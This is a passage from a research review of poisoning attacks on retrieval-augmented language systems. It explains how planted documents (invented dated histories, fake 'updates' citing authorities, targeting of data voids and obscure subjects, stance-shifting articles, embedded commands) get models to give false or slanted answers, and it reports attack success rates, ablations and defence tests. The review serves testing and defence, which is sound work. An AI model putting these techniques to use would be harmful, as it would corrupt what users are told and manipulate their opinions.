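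### Invented histories in graph-based systems

In graph-based RAG, a language model first reads the corpus and extracts people, places and other things, along with the relations between them. The system stores these as a network called a knowledge graph and groups closely linked items into communities. For each question, it retrieves parts of the graph instead of passing retrieved passages straight to the model. A "local" search starts from items that resemble the question, while a "global" search ranks summaries of whole communities.

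A planted passage must therefore still work after the system breaks it into items and relations. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary planted texts work poorly after this step. A copy of the question contains few complete facts to extract, and a bare false claim forms a small, isolated community that ranks low.

The attack presents the false claim as an update to the true one. The attacker asks the system the target question, notes its answer, and has a language model write a short dated history. The history starts with what was known earlier, then gives the true answer, and ends with the false answer as the latest development. The true answer links the planted items to the genuine part of the graph, and the dates make the false answer look current.

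Chen and colleagues justify this with a measure called conditional perplexity, which is high when a text is surprising given what is already known:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

$X$ is the existing knowledge, $Y$ is the new text, and $|Y|$ is its length in tokens. Suppose a false claim of 10 tokens has a probability of $2^{-40}$ given the true fact. Its conditional perplexity is $2^{40/10}$, or 16. Now suppose the text begins with 10 tokens of invented history, which have a probability of $2^{-30}$ and make the claim almost certain. The conditional perplexity of the whole text is then $2^{30/20}$, or about 2.8.

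But much of this fall comes from averaging the surprise over more tokens. Even if the history were as improbable as the bare claim, the value would fall to $2^{40/20}$, or 4. Chen and colleagues also assume, rather than measure, that the claim is almost certain given the history. The formula is therefore weak evidence about why the attack works.

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over a collection of stories, a collection of medical guidelines and a set of questions that require several facts. PoisonedRAG used five texts per question, and the other attacks used one.

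| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, global search | 11% | 19% | 32% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40% | 54% | 72% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33% | 58% | 65% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Ordinary RAG | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On ordinary RAG, one text from CorruptRAG or KEPo did as well as five from PoisonedRAG, and KEPo's invented history worked no better than CorruptRAG's claim that the true answer was outdated. The invented history helped only in graph-based systems, which suggests that it mainly works by getting the false claim into the right part of the graph, though it may also persuade the model somewhat.

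Chen and colleagues tested the history with parts removed, using the story collection and LightRAG's local search. The attack success rate (ASR) was 63% with the full text, 45% without the part leading up to the true answer, 47% without the part from the true answer to the false one, and 37% without either. Length may explain some of the drop, since in a separate test ASR rose with length up to about 100 words.

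### Updates that contradict nothing

Some systems compare the retrieved passages with one another, or with the model's prior knowledge, before answering. This step, called conflict resolution, should catch a text that contradicts every other source. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a planted text that avoids such a contradiction.

One example is the question of who runs Apple. A false document that simply names someone else would conflict with everything written about the company, so the attacker invents a recent event in which the chief executive steps down and a successor takes over. Older passages remain correct as descriptions of the past, so a system that checks for contradictions finds few. To choose a suitable event, the attacker asks a publicly available language model about the subject and uses the reply to guess what information the target system has. The planted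 text also cites authorities as the source of the event.

The invented event $e$ has to satisfy three conditions:

$$\mathcal{F} \cup \{e\} \not\models \bot, \qquad \mathcal{F} \cup \{e\} \models \tilde{y}, \qquad e \models \neg y^*$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of known facts, $y^*$ the true answer and $\tilde{y}$ the false one. $\models$ means "implies", and $\bot$ means a contradiction. The event must be consistent with the known facts, imply the false answer when combined with them, and rule out the true answer on its own.

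These conditions can be met together only if the known facts are about a particular time. A planted document can announce a new chief executive without contradicting "This person was chief executive last year", but no later event could make Brazil the winner of the first World Cup, which Uruguay won. For questions with permanent answers, the planter has to claim that the record was wrong, which creates the conflict the method is meant to avoid.

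The researchers planted one document per question and tested three conflict-resolution methods with five models on three datasets. Their attack had the highest attack success rate in 35 of the 45 combinations and beat the strongest earlier attack by 9.7 points on average. Without conflict resolution, the average lead was 4.9 points.

The results varied greatly between models. One of the three methods, AstuteRAG, has the model write down its own knowledge and reconcile it with the passages.

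| Model | Conflict resolution | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| | AstuteRAG | 61% | 72% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 69% | 84% | 59% |
| | AstuteRAG | 11% | 23% | 8% |

With AstuteRAG, most of these planted texts failed against GPT-5.2 but not against DeepSeek-V3.2. A method that relies on the model's own knowledge probably works better when the model can answer more questions without retrieval or favors its own answers more strongly, but these figures do not show which. Another method, FaithfulRAG, made GPT-5.2 slightly more vulnerable on Natural Questions, raising the ASR to 76%. PURPOSE was not always the most effective attack on GPT-5.2. Without conflict resolution, the rival attack PARADOX reached an ASR of 76% on Natural Questions and 96% on HotpotQA.

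### The same attack in different tests

Three of these teams tested AuthChain with one document per question, 100 questions per dataset and $k = 5$. Each row gives the range of ASRs across the models listed.

| Test | Models | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Six, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| Lu and colleagues | Four small open models | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
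| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 | 40–42% | 71–72% | 33–40% |

The first and third tests used the same published question sets, but the ASR on Natural Questions was about half as high in the third. The third test used newer models, which may resist the attack better. The third team also rebuilt AuthChain from its description and had a model judge the answers, whereas Chang and colleagues used substring matching. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

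CorruptRAG's ASR fell even more in a retest. It was originally 84% to 98% across all datasets and models, but Lu and colleagues measured 28% to 58% for the fixed wording and 55% to 77% for the rewritten version, using smaller models and their stricter rule for counting successes. A published ASR for a one-document attack is therefore a poor estimate of the attack's ASR on another system. It is safer to run several of the attacks on that system and report the highest rate.

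### Which device does the work

Ablations that remove one part of the text at a time suggest that no single word matters much. In CorruptRAG, deleting any one of "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" or "correct" from the fixed wording lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to between 91% and 94%. However, the remaining words still contrasted an old answer with a new one, so the contrast itself may still matter.

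The order of the parts mattered more. Putting the question at the end of the fixed-wording text lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 78%, although the retriever returned the text just as often. Asserting the false answer before dismissing the true one lowered it to 88%.

The evidence is strongest for citing an authority, because Chang and colleagues tested the same false documents with and without one. But their authority text also included a recent date, so the test cannot separate the effect of the institution from the effect of the date. ToxicRAG's results suggest that the number of institutions matters little once there are at least five.

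A tester can separate the effects of the three devices (mentioning the true answer, naming a source and giving a recent date) by writing eight versions of each planted text, one for every combination. All eight should have the same false answer and copy of the question, and be about the same length, with neutral filler where a device is missing. Testing 100 questions this way takes 800 model answers. Placing the text directly among the passages given to the model removes differences in retrieval, which would otherwise have hidden the effect of authority in AuthChain.

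### Real updates look similar

A model that rejected any single document contradicting several others would resist most of these attacks, but it would also miss real news. The day after a company appoints a new chief executive, a corpus may hold one passage with the new name and dozens with the old one. Accepting a claimed update is therefore not always a mistake, even when the claim turns out to be false.

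Style does little to distinguish true texts from false ones, because both can use the same devices. Chang and colleagues rewrote genuine supporting documents as chains of evidence and mixed them with false documents. When half of the documents were false, the rewriting raised the average accuracy of three GPT models from 80% to 88%. A filter that removed texts with complete, well-organised evidence would therefore remove some of the best true ones.

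Better evidence comes from outside the text:

- **Whether the answer can change.** A company's chief executive can, and the winner of a past tournament can't. Historians do sometimes correct the record, but such a claim needs much stronger support than a report of a new appointment.
- **Where the claim comes from.** A passage that cites the British Film Institute is not a publication of the British Film Institute. A system can look for the original announcement and check that it contains the claim. Chang and colleagues recommend judging the origin and credibility of the evidence instead of relying on the authority that a text cites.
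- **Whether independent sources agree.** A real appointment soon appears in news reports and on the company's own site. Copies of one report add nothing, and in the first hours even a true update may have only one source.
- **When the text entered the corpus.** A planter can write any date into a document but usually can't alter the date on which the system indexed it. A recent indexing date does not prove that a claim is false, but it tells the operator which claims have had little time to attract a correction.

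Wang, Zhu and colleagues also call for defences that check the origin and timing of a claimed update, because looking for contradictions is not enough.

A test should include real updates alongside false ones. The tester can collect questions whose answers changed after the model's training ended and, for each question, give the model one genuine passage with the new answer and several older passages. A second set uses invented changes of the same kind, with the same number of older passages. Both sets should keep the source and date information the real system would show, because the model needs it to tell real updates from false ones. A system that accepts 90% of the real updates and 85% of the false ones is barely telling them apart. One that accepts 10% of each has a low attack success rate but would be of little use for questions whose answers have changed.

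## Choosing the questions: which kinds are most easily corrupted

The same attack on the same system can have very different success rates on two sets of questions. The best-supported explanation is the model's prior knowledge. If the model learned the answer in training, it may resist a false passage, but if the subject was absent from its training, it can only rely on the retrieved passages. Other properties of a question probably matter too, but researchers have rarely varied them one at a time.

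### Prior knowledge against an altered document

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) is an early study measuring how models choose between answers learned in training and those given in a document. Its 1,294 questions cover drug dosages, sports records, recent news, years, personal names and places. Each question comes with a text containing the answer, taken from the medical reference site UpToDate, the Associated Press or Wikipedia.

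The researchers then changed the answer in the text. They made ten versions of most numbers by multiplying them by factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, a model wrote slightly, significantly and comically altered versions. Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

Six models answered each question without a document and then with one. GPT-4o got 46.7% right without a document, ranging from 8.8% on news to 62.8% on sports records, and 94.1% right with the correct document. The table covers the cases in which the model was right without a document and was then given a wrong one.

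| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o gave up a correct answer in about three cases out of five (60.8%). The paper also reports a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, and for every model this figure is exactly half the other. Wu and colleagues seem to have averaged in an equal number of cases in which the document was right, so the larger figure is the adoption rate.

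They also measured how sure a model was by the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer without documents. Surer models adopted the document's answer less often, but the size of the effect varied widely by subject. In the subject with the strongest effect, a model that was 10 percentage points surer adopted the document's answer 4.5 points less often. In the subject with the weakest, the difference was one point, so even complete certainty would have given little protection.

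A model's confidence is also a poor sign that its answer is right. Llama-3 gave its answers about names an average probability of 77%, but only 16.5% of them were right. A tester should therefore record both the model's confidence and whether its answer was right.

The rates depend on the set-up. Each model read one document, and GPT-4o's adoption rate fell from 58% to 38% when the researchers added four more texts on similar subjects. GPT-4 followed the document less often when told to use its own judgement than when told to rely strictly on the text. All six models have since been superseded.

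### How far the false answer lies from the true one

Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a false value less often the further it lay from their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It rejected documents that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg and accepted one that gave 45 mg. On a question about a tennis player's doubles partner, it accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

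A false dose of 45 mg is easier to plant than one of 300 mg, and harder for a user to notice. But the size of an error means little if the reference answer is wrong. One published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 200 metres a second. GPT-4o accepted a value ten times as large, about eight minutes, which is closer to a possible time.

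The plausibility of the false answers can therefore distort a comparison between kinds of question. If the false answers are plausible in one group and absurd in another, the first group will look easier to corrupt whatever its subject. The randomly invented wrong answers in PoisonedRAG probably varied in plausibility.

### Known and unknown answers in newer models

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) is a larger test, with 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, a model wrote one passage that supported the true answer, one that supported a false answer and one that did not contain the answer, all of similar length and in the same news style. The tested models first answered without a passage, which showed what each already knew.

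Some events happened before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data ends, and some happened after. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer when given only the false passage. Their instructions were to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
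|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted most false claims about older events but very few about newer ones. However, an event's date is only a rough guide to whether a model can answer questions about it, because models lack information about many events from before their cutoff. GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422 of 1,825 older questions without a passage, while DeepSeek-V3 could answer only 749.

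DeepSeek-V3 adopted 91.6% of the false answers on the older questions it could not answer. Together with its overall rate, this gives the rate for the questions it could answer:

$$\frac{0.799 \times 1825 - 0.916 \times 1076}{749} \approx 0.63$$

The same calculation gives about 70% for Llama 4 Maverick on questions it could answer, against 92.8% on questions it could not. Both models were corrupted less often on questions they could answer, but the planted documents still changed their correct answers most of the time.

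The operator's instruction can remove this protection. Lai and Huang also told the models to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. Despite the reliability check, this instruction gives the passage priority over the model's own knowledge. GPT-5.1's adoption rate on older events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. In all five models, adoption rose more on questions the model could answer without the passage.

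One model both wrote the passages and judged most of the answers. A second judge agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200, so the judging is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points.

*FutureBench* did not test the newest systems, but *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and four other models, including versions of Claude and Gemini. On all but one of its datasets, the models mostly chose the document's answer over their own. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often. Every model was much more likely to keep its answer when it told the user about the conflict, though this doesn't prove that noticing the conflict caused the model to keep its answer.

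### Famous and obscure subjects

An operator often cannot check what a model knows about every question, but can look up how well known a subject is. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a certain film. The questions were sorted into three equal groups by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia views, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. Each false answer was another entity of the same type, stated in one plain sentence before the question.

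In the simplest test, four of the five models adopted the false answer at similar rates for obscure and famous subjects, but Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 94.7% for obscure subjects to 72.0% for famous ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%, and rates this close to 100% left little room for any difference to show. The models may also have treated a bare sentence from the user as something to assume for the sake of the question, which they might do less readily with a retrieved passage.

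Popularity mattered more when the model had already given its own answer and then read that a new source disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer for 84.6% of the least viewed subjects and 53.8% of the most viewed. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views (a 2.7-fold rise in views, if the logarithm is natural) cut the odds of adoption by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. For a model that adopted the false answer 80% of the time, a 35% cut in the odds would lower that rate to 72%.

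This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its questions come from one collection, but it suggests that a subject's fame protects a system better if the model has to state its own answer before reading the documents, which most RAG systems don't require.

Models can abandon their trained answers when given any text, even irrelevant text. Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that this happened in over 60% of cases. A model that answers a question correctly with no documents may therefore get it wrong when given five irrelevant passages. An extra control run with irrelevant passages measures how much of the lost accuracy is unrelated to the false claim.

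### When there is no true document to find

A question is easy to corrupt when the model never learned the answer and no page in the corpus gives it. An example might be who chaired a small town's water board in 1987. Researchers who study search engines call such a gap a data void. When someone first publishes a page that answers the question, no other page in the corpus contradicts it.

This case is so easy to exploit because, with no true passages, $t$ is zero in the earlier measure $m/(m+t)$, the planted share of the texts that offer an answer. One planted text among five then makes up 100% of the evidence, and it only needs to outrank texts that do not answer the question.

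The two safeguards tend to fail together because models learn from much the same public text that fills the corpora, so a subject that few people have written about is missing from both. For example, a model might be unable to answer 30% of users' questions, and the corpus might lack a true passage for 30%. If the two gaps were independent, 9% of questions would have neither safeguard, but this would rise to 30% if the gaps covered the same questions.

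*FutureBench* comes close to simulating an information void by asking about events after the models' training cutoff. Without retrieved text, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions, and the only passage they read was false. The best available response was to say they didn't know, but six models adopted between 71.6% and 94.1% of the false answers.

Asking for more caution did not help the models tell true passages from false ones. When told to check the passage, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 247 fewer false answers, but 243 of those became refusals. Its adoption rate fell by 10.7 points, while its accuracy with true passages fell by 15.6 points, from 71.6% to 56.0%. A model with nothing to compare a passage against can refuse to answer, but it will also refuse when the passage is true.

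These were voids only because the researchers supplied a single passage. True reports of real news events soon appear, but an obscure subject may never get any. Standard collections don't help test lasting voids, because most of their questions come with a passage that answers them. A tester can create such voids by deleting the true passages for half of the questions from a copy of the corpus and running the attack, then restoring them and repeating the attack with the other half's passages deleted. Each question is then tested with and without true documents, and nothing else differs.

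### Answers that change and answers that combine facts

A claimed update is more believable when the fact could really have changed, as the attacks with invented successors showed. That suggests that questions about office-holders are easier to corrupt than questions about past events. But the evidence from ordinary contradicting passages suggests the opposite. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found in their DynamicQA dataset that a context is less able to change a model's answer when the model's own knowledge of the fact is inconsistent. They looked at changing and disputed facts because, as *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) explains, the training data contains several versions of such facts, which should leave the model unsure of them.

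This seems to contradict *ClashEval*, in which models followed the document more when they were unsure. But DynamicQA measures how much a context shifts a model's answers, while *ClashEval* counts how often the model gives one particular false answer. The results may also depend on how researchers identify changing facts. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that it did not predict adoption after he accounted for popularity. His questions were mostly about fixed facts, such as a film's director, so the edits probably reflected volunteers' activity more than real change.

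The evidence that combining facts makes a question easier to corrupt is indirect. *One Shot Dominance* reports that AuthChain works on complex questions that need several facts, but this does not show that they are easier to corrupt than simple ones. Zou and colleagues' plain false passages succeeded more often on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts, than on Natural Questions, but the difference probably came largely from retrieval. When they put one false text directly among the five passages the model read, the success rates were 54% and 48%, a difference well within chance for 100 questions per set.

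A cleaner test would build both kinds of question from the same facts. "Who directed this film?" and "Where was this director born?" are single questions, and "Where was the director of this film born?" combines them. The tester could plant the same false birthplace for the second and third questions and compare how often the model adopts it, using only films for which the model answers all three correctly without any retrieved documents.

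### Names, numbers and yes or no

No experiment cited here isolates the effect of answer type. *ClashEval* included numbers and names but altered them by different rules, and there is no way to say whether doubling a dose is a bigger change than turning Miami into Fort Lauderdale. In *FutureBench*, only 2.3% of the false passages came from changing a number by rule.

Yes-or-no questions have only one possible false answer, so a model that guesses will often give it without any attack. Those guesses count toward the ASR unless the tester subtracts the control run's rate. Substring matching also works badly here, because the letters "no" occur in "I do not know". The tester should either have the model choose from fixed options, including one for insufficient evidence, or read the answers by hand.

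Numeric answers need a tolerance set in advance. If the target answer is 45 mg, the scoring rules should state whether "40 to 50 mg" counts as a success.

### Disputed questions

The question of whether abortion should be legal has no agreed answer for an attacker to replace with a false one. The attacker can only push the system's answer towards one side, possibly without making any false statements.

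In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on 30 disputed topics from the debate site ProCon.org. They took existing articles that argued for their chosen side and added a short string of words to the start of each, which made the retriever rank it higher. To choose the words, they got the system to repeat its retrieved passages and trained a copy of its retriever on them. The model then read three passages that mostly argued for the chosen side.

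A second model rated each answer as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2). The researchers counted an attack as successful if it moved the answer towards the chosen side. With Llama-3 and one common retriever, the attack succeeded on 16 of the 30 topics in each direction. Across four retrievers and three models, the success rate ranged from 30% to 57%.

Even without an attack, 7% to 10% of the answers changed when the researchers asked the same questions twice with an unchanged corpus. Thirty topics is also a very small sample. For what appears to be the same set-up, the figure is 53% in one of the paper's tables and 63% in another, a difference of three topics.

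Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, tried to shift answers to many questions on the same topic with the same few documents. GPT-4o wrote up to 40 questions for each of more than 80 topics, and the researchers edited five low-ranked articles per topic to rank well for all of that topic's questions. Their main score was the average change in the answers on the scale from 0 to 2. With a small Qwen model, it was 0.49 with the attack and 0.23 without it, so nearly half of the apparent effect was ordinary variation. For PoisonedRAG, the change was 0.33, but only 0.09 after subtracting that variation.

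The two papers use the same name, average stance variation, for different quantities. Suppose one neutral answer becomes supporting by chance and another becomes opposing. *FlippedRAG* counts movement towards the target as positive and movement away as negative, so the average is zero. Gong and colleagues ignore the direction, so the average is 1. Their score can never be negative and grows with any randomness in the answers, so they have to subtract a baseline. Their 0.49 is not comparable with the 0.67 to 0.70 that *FlippedRAG* reports for its best retriever.

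An attack's chance of success also depends on the model's answer before the attack. If that answer already supports a proposal, an attack cannot make it more supportive on a three-point scale. Testers should record the clean answers over several runs, attack in both directions and report how many answers started at each point. They should also check whether the attacked answer still mentions the strongest argument on the other side, because a summary can leave it out and still count as neutral.

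*FlippedRAG* also measured the effect on people. On a seven-point scale, users of the attacked system rated their support for medical aid in dying at 2.66 on average, against 4.70 for users of the clean one. Their support was also lower for corporate income tax (2.70 against 3.59) and higher for genetically modified organisms (5.55 against 4.88), as the attackers intended. For a disputed question, users' opinions may be a more useful outcome to measure than the wording of an answer, though measuring them takes far more work.

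### Why dataset averages mislead

The ToxicRAG attack by Lu and colleagues succeeded on 86% to 91% of the target questions from Natural Questions, which were typed into Google, but only 61% to 63% of those from MS-MARCO, which were typed into Bing. This gap may not be due to the kind of question in each dataset.

But the MS-MARCO index was far larger, and a planted document reached the top five for only 66% of MS-MARCO questions, compared with 100% for Natural Questions. Dividing the ASR by the retrieval rate gives the approximate adoption rate.

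| Model | Natural Questions: ASR | Natural Questions: adopted if retrieved | MS-MARCO: ASR | MS-MARCO: adopted if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 88% | 62% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 88% | 63% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86% | 86% | 61% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 91% | 62% | 94% |

After accounting for retrieval success, the gap between Natural Questions and MS-MARCO reverses slightly. The reversal means little, because the MS-MARCO questions on which retrieval succeeded may also have had weaker genuine passages. But the figures don't support the idea that the models accepted false answers to Natural Questions more readily.

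The order of the datasets also depends on the attack and the retriever. With a plain PoisonedRAG text on the same indexes, the ASR was higher on MS-MARCO than on Natural Questions for three of the four models. When Lu and colleagues used their own attack with a different retriever, bge-large, the ASR was 79% on Natural Questions, 67% on MS-MARCO and 63% on HotpotQA. The 12-point gap between Natural Questions and MS-MARCO was less than half the original gap, and MS-MARCO moved ahead of HotpotQA.

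### A fair comparison

A fair test of two kinds of question should use the same index for both, either the full corpus or the highest-ranking texts from it. The retriever, $k$ and the instruction to the model should also be the same for all questions. Otherwise the results will reflect differences in the index or other settings, not just the kind of question.

The tester should also choose the false answers by a common rule before any attack, making each the same type as the true answer and about equally plausible. All the planted texts should be the same length and produced by the same procedure, because the way they are written can strongly affect the results. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), replacing a one-sentence false statement with a fluent passage raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points and by as much as 57. Jeripity Venkata uses the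 same difference to explain two earlier results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent texts and found that models followed the document about 96% of the time.

The tester has to sort the questions before the attack. They ask the model each question without documents, preferably five times, and mark it as known, uncertain or unknown. They then run the questions with clean documents to see whether the top-k contains a true passage. These labels apply only to the model and corpus tested, so the tester has to repeat the sorting when either changes. Other labels can be assigned once: the subject's popularity, whether the answer changes over time, whether it combines several facts, and the answer type.

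Obscure subjects are also the ones that models don't know and corpora don't cover, so comparing obscure questions with famous ones will mix several effects unless the tester compares them within the same knowledge group. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between adoption rates of 70% and 50% requires somewhat over 90 questions per group, so a hundred questions split into eight groups are too few.

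The results should then appear for each group, along with the mix of questions:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_{c} w_c\, \mathrm{ASR}_c$$

where $w_c$ is the share of questions in group $c$. DeepSeek-V3's rates of 63% on known answers and 92% on unknown ones average 80% in *FutureBench*, where it knew 41% of the answers to the older questions. If users mostly asked things it knew, say 80% of the time, the same model would average 69%. If it knew only 20%, the average would be 86%. An operator who knows roughly what users ask can put those shares into the formula and get a better estimate than any published average provides.

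## False statements compared with embedded instructions

A planted document can change a model's answer by making a false statement or by giving the model an instruction, which need not claim anything about the world. For example, a text stating that Tim Cook runs OpenAI is a false statement, while a text telling the model to reply "Tim Cook" to anyone who asks who runs OpenAI is an embedded instruction. Both can produce the same answer, so the attack success rate alone does not show which of the two a system is vulnerable to.

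A false statement works when the model treats it as evidence. An embedded instruction is neither true nor false, and it can work even if nothing in the text is believable, as long as the model treats it as a request.

| | False statement | Embedded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A false answer to certain questions | Any behaviour the system is capable of, including a false answer |
| Traces in the document | Ordinary prose, which only outside knowledge can expose | A command addressed to the model |
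| Traces in the answer | The cited text supports the answer | The cited text may give no reason for the answer |
| Reach | Answers, and actions that depend on the claim | Answers, and actions unrelated to the question |
| Remedy | Check the source and compare evidence | Ignore commands in documents and limit what the system can do |

Attackers can hide commands from people because only the model has to read them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research assistants, cites a large study of instructions embedded in real web pages, most of them invisible to human readers. The damage a command can do depends on what the system is able to do. An order to send an e-mail is harmless in a chatbot that can only write answers, but not in an agent with access to a mailbox.

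### Why ranking instructions does not solve the problem

A model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and the retrieved texts as one sequence of tokens. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) notes that an agent has no structural mechanism for separating them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the operator's first, then the user's, and then any that appear in material such as search results. When two instructions conflict, the model should behave as if the lower-ranked one were absent.

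Developers have a clear training target for embedded instructions. They can add a command to a document and train the model to give the same answer it gave without the command.

No such target exists for false statements. The operator has told the model to answer from the documents, so a passage naming a new chief executive supplies what the operator asked for and does not conflict with any instruction. If the model treated every retrieved statement as absent, it would answer from its prior knowledge alone, and retrieval would be pointless. It would have to ignore only the false statements, but the ranking does not identify them, because true and false passages arrive by the same route and have the same rank.

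A model that never obeyed an embedded instruction could therefore still answer "Tim Cook". Xu and colleagues similarly write in their survey that detecting injected commands and training models to resist them can reduce harm once a text reaches the model, but neither is enough to prevent corpus poisoning.

### Five planted texts, then one

Zou and colleagues compared false statements with embedded instructions on PaLM 2, planting five texts per question. They included the target question in each instruction to help it rank higher in retrieval. The table compares the results for the instructions with the black-box results given earlier for PoisonedRAG. The retrieval score is again the average share of the top five retrieved texts that were planted.

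| Dataset | Instructions: retrieval score | Instructions: ASR | False statements: retrieval score | False statements: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 62% | 0.96 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 0.99 | 93% | 1.00 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 0.75 | 71% | 0.89 | 91% |

Some of the gap comes from retrieval. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the false statements led by only six points.

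The earlier results for one to five false texts give a rough estimate of how much of the gap weaker retrieval explains on the other datasets. On Natural Questions, the instructions filled 3.65 of the five places on average. False statements with that average would have had an ASR of about 73% to 89%, depending on how they were spread over the questions. The instructions reached 62%. Weaker retrieval therefore explains roughly 8 to 24 points of the 35-point gap, and the rest comes from how PaLM 2 responded to the texts. On MS-MARCO, the same estimate gives 74% to 91%, so retrieval could explain almost the whole gap.

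The order reversed in a test with one planted text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared an embedded instruction with a plain PoisonedRAG text and CorruptRAG, which calls the true answer outdated. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, using the fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG.

| Dataset | Plain false statement | Instruction | CorruptRAG |
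|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52% | 67% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 78% | 84% |
| MS-MARCO | 61% | 64% | 85% |

The embedded instruction beat the plain false statement by 3 to 28 points in all 12 combinations of four GPT models and three datasets, even though the retriever returned the instruction less often on two of the datasets. CorruptRAG beat the instruction in all 12 combinations.

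A likely reason for the reversal is that five false statements can fill the top-k, but a single one has to compete with genuine passages, whereas a command can succeed without outweighing any evidence. But the two tests used different models and planted texts, so they do not isolate this effect. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### What a detector and a warning catch

The CorruptRAG researchers suspected that a reader might take their fixed wording for an instruction, so they tested it against two defences designed to counter embedded instructions. In one test, GPT-4o mini judged whether each retrieved text contained explicit instructions, and the system removed the flagged texts. GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers.

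| Dataset | Instructions flagged | ASR afterwards | CorruptRAG texts flagged | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 95% | 6% | 10% | 94% |
| HotpotQA | 96% | 5% | 0% | 97% |
| MS-MARCO | 83% | 6% | 0% | 92% |

The detector's task was to find commands, and the CorruptRAG texts contained none, so it was working correctly when it let them through. A better detector of the same kind would presumably let even more of them through.

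The reported false alarms are harder to interpret. The detector passed 99% of genuine texts in the instruction test but only about 80% in the CorruptRAG test, although most of the genuine texts should have been the same in both. The researchers would have gotten 80% if they had divided the four genuine texts by all five retrieved texts. Operators would need a separate measurement to know how many good documents such a detector would remove.

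The other defence was a line in the operator's prompt that told the model to ignore any instructions below it. The researchers tested it on GPT-4 Turbo because that model follows instructions better than GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Instruction: no warning | Instruction: with warning | CorruptRAG: no warning | CorruptRAG: with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78% | 63% | 94% | 94% |
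| HotpotQA | 93% | 78% | 97% | 98% |
| MS-MARCO | 77% | 57% | 94% | 93% |

The warning stopped between a sixth and a quarter of the successful instructions and had no real effect on CorruptRAG. It was crude because the user's question also came below it, so a model that took it literally would have ignored the question. A more precise warning might stop more instructions, but there is little reason to expect it to stop more false statements.

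The instructions in both tests followed one simple pattern. Someone who knew about the detector could phrase a command less openly, so the detector would probably catch at most 95% in practice.

### How well newer models resist each

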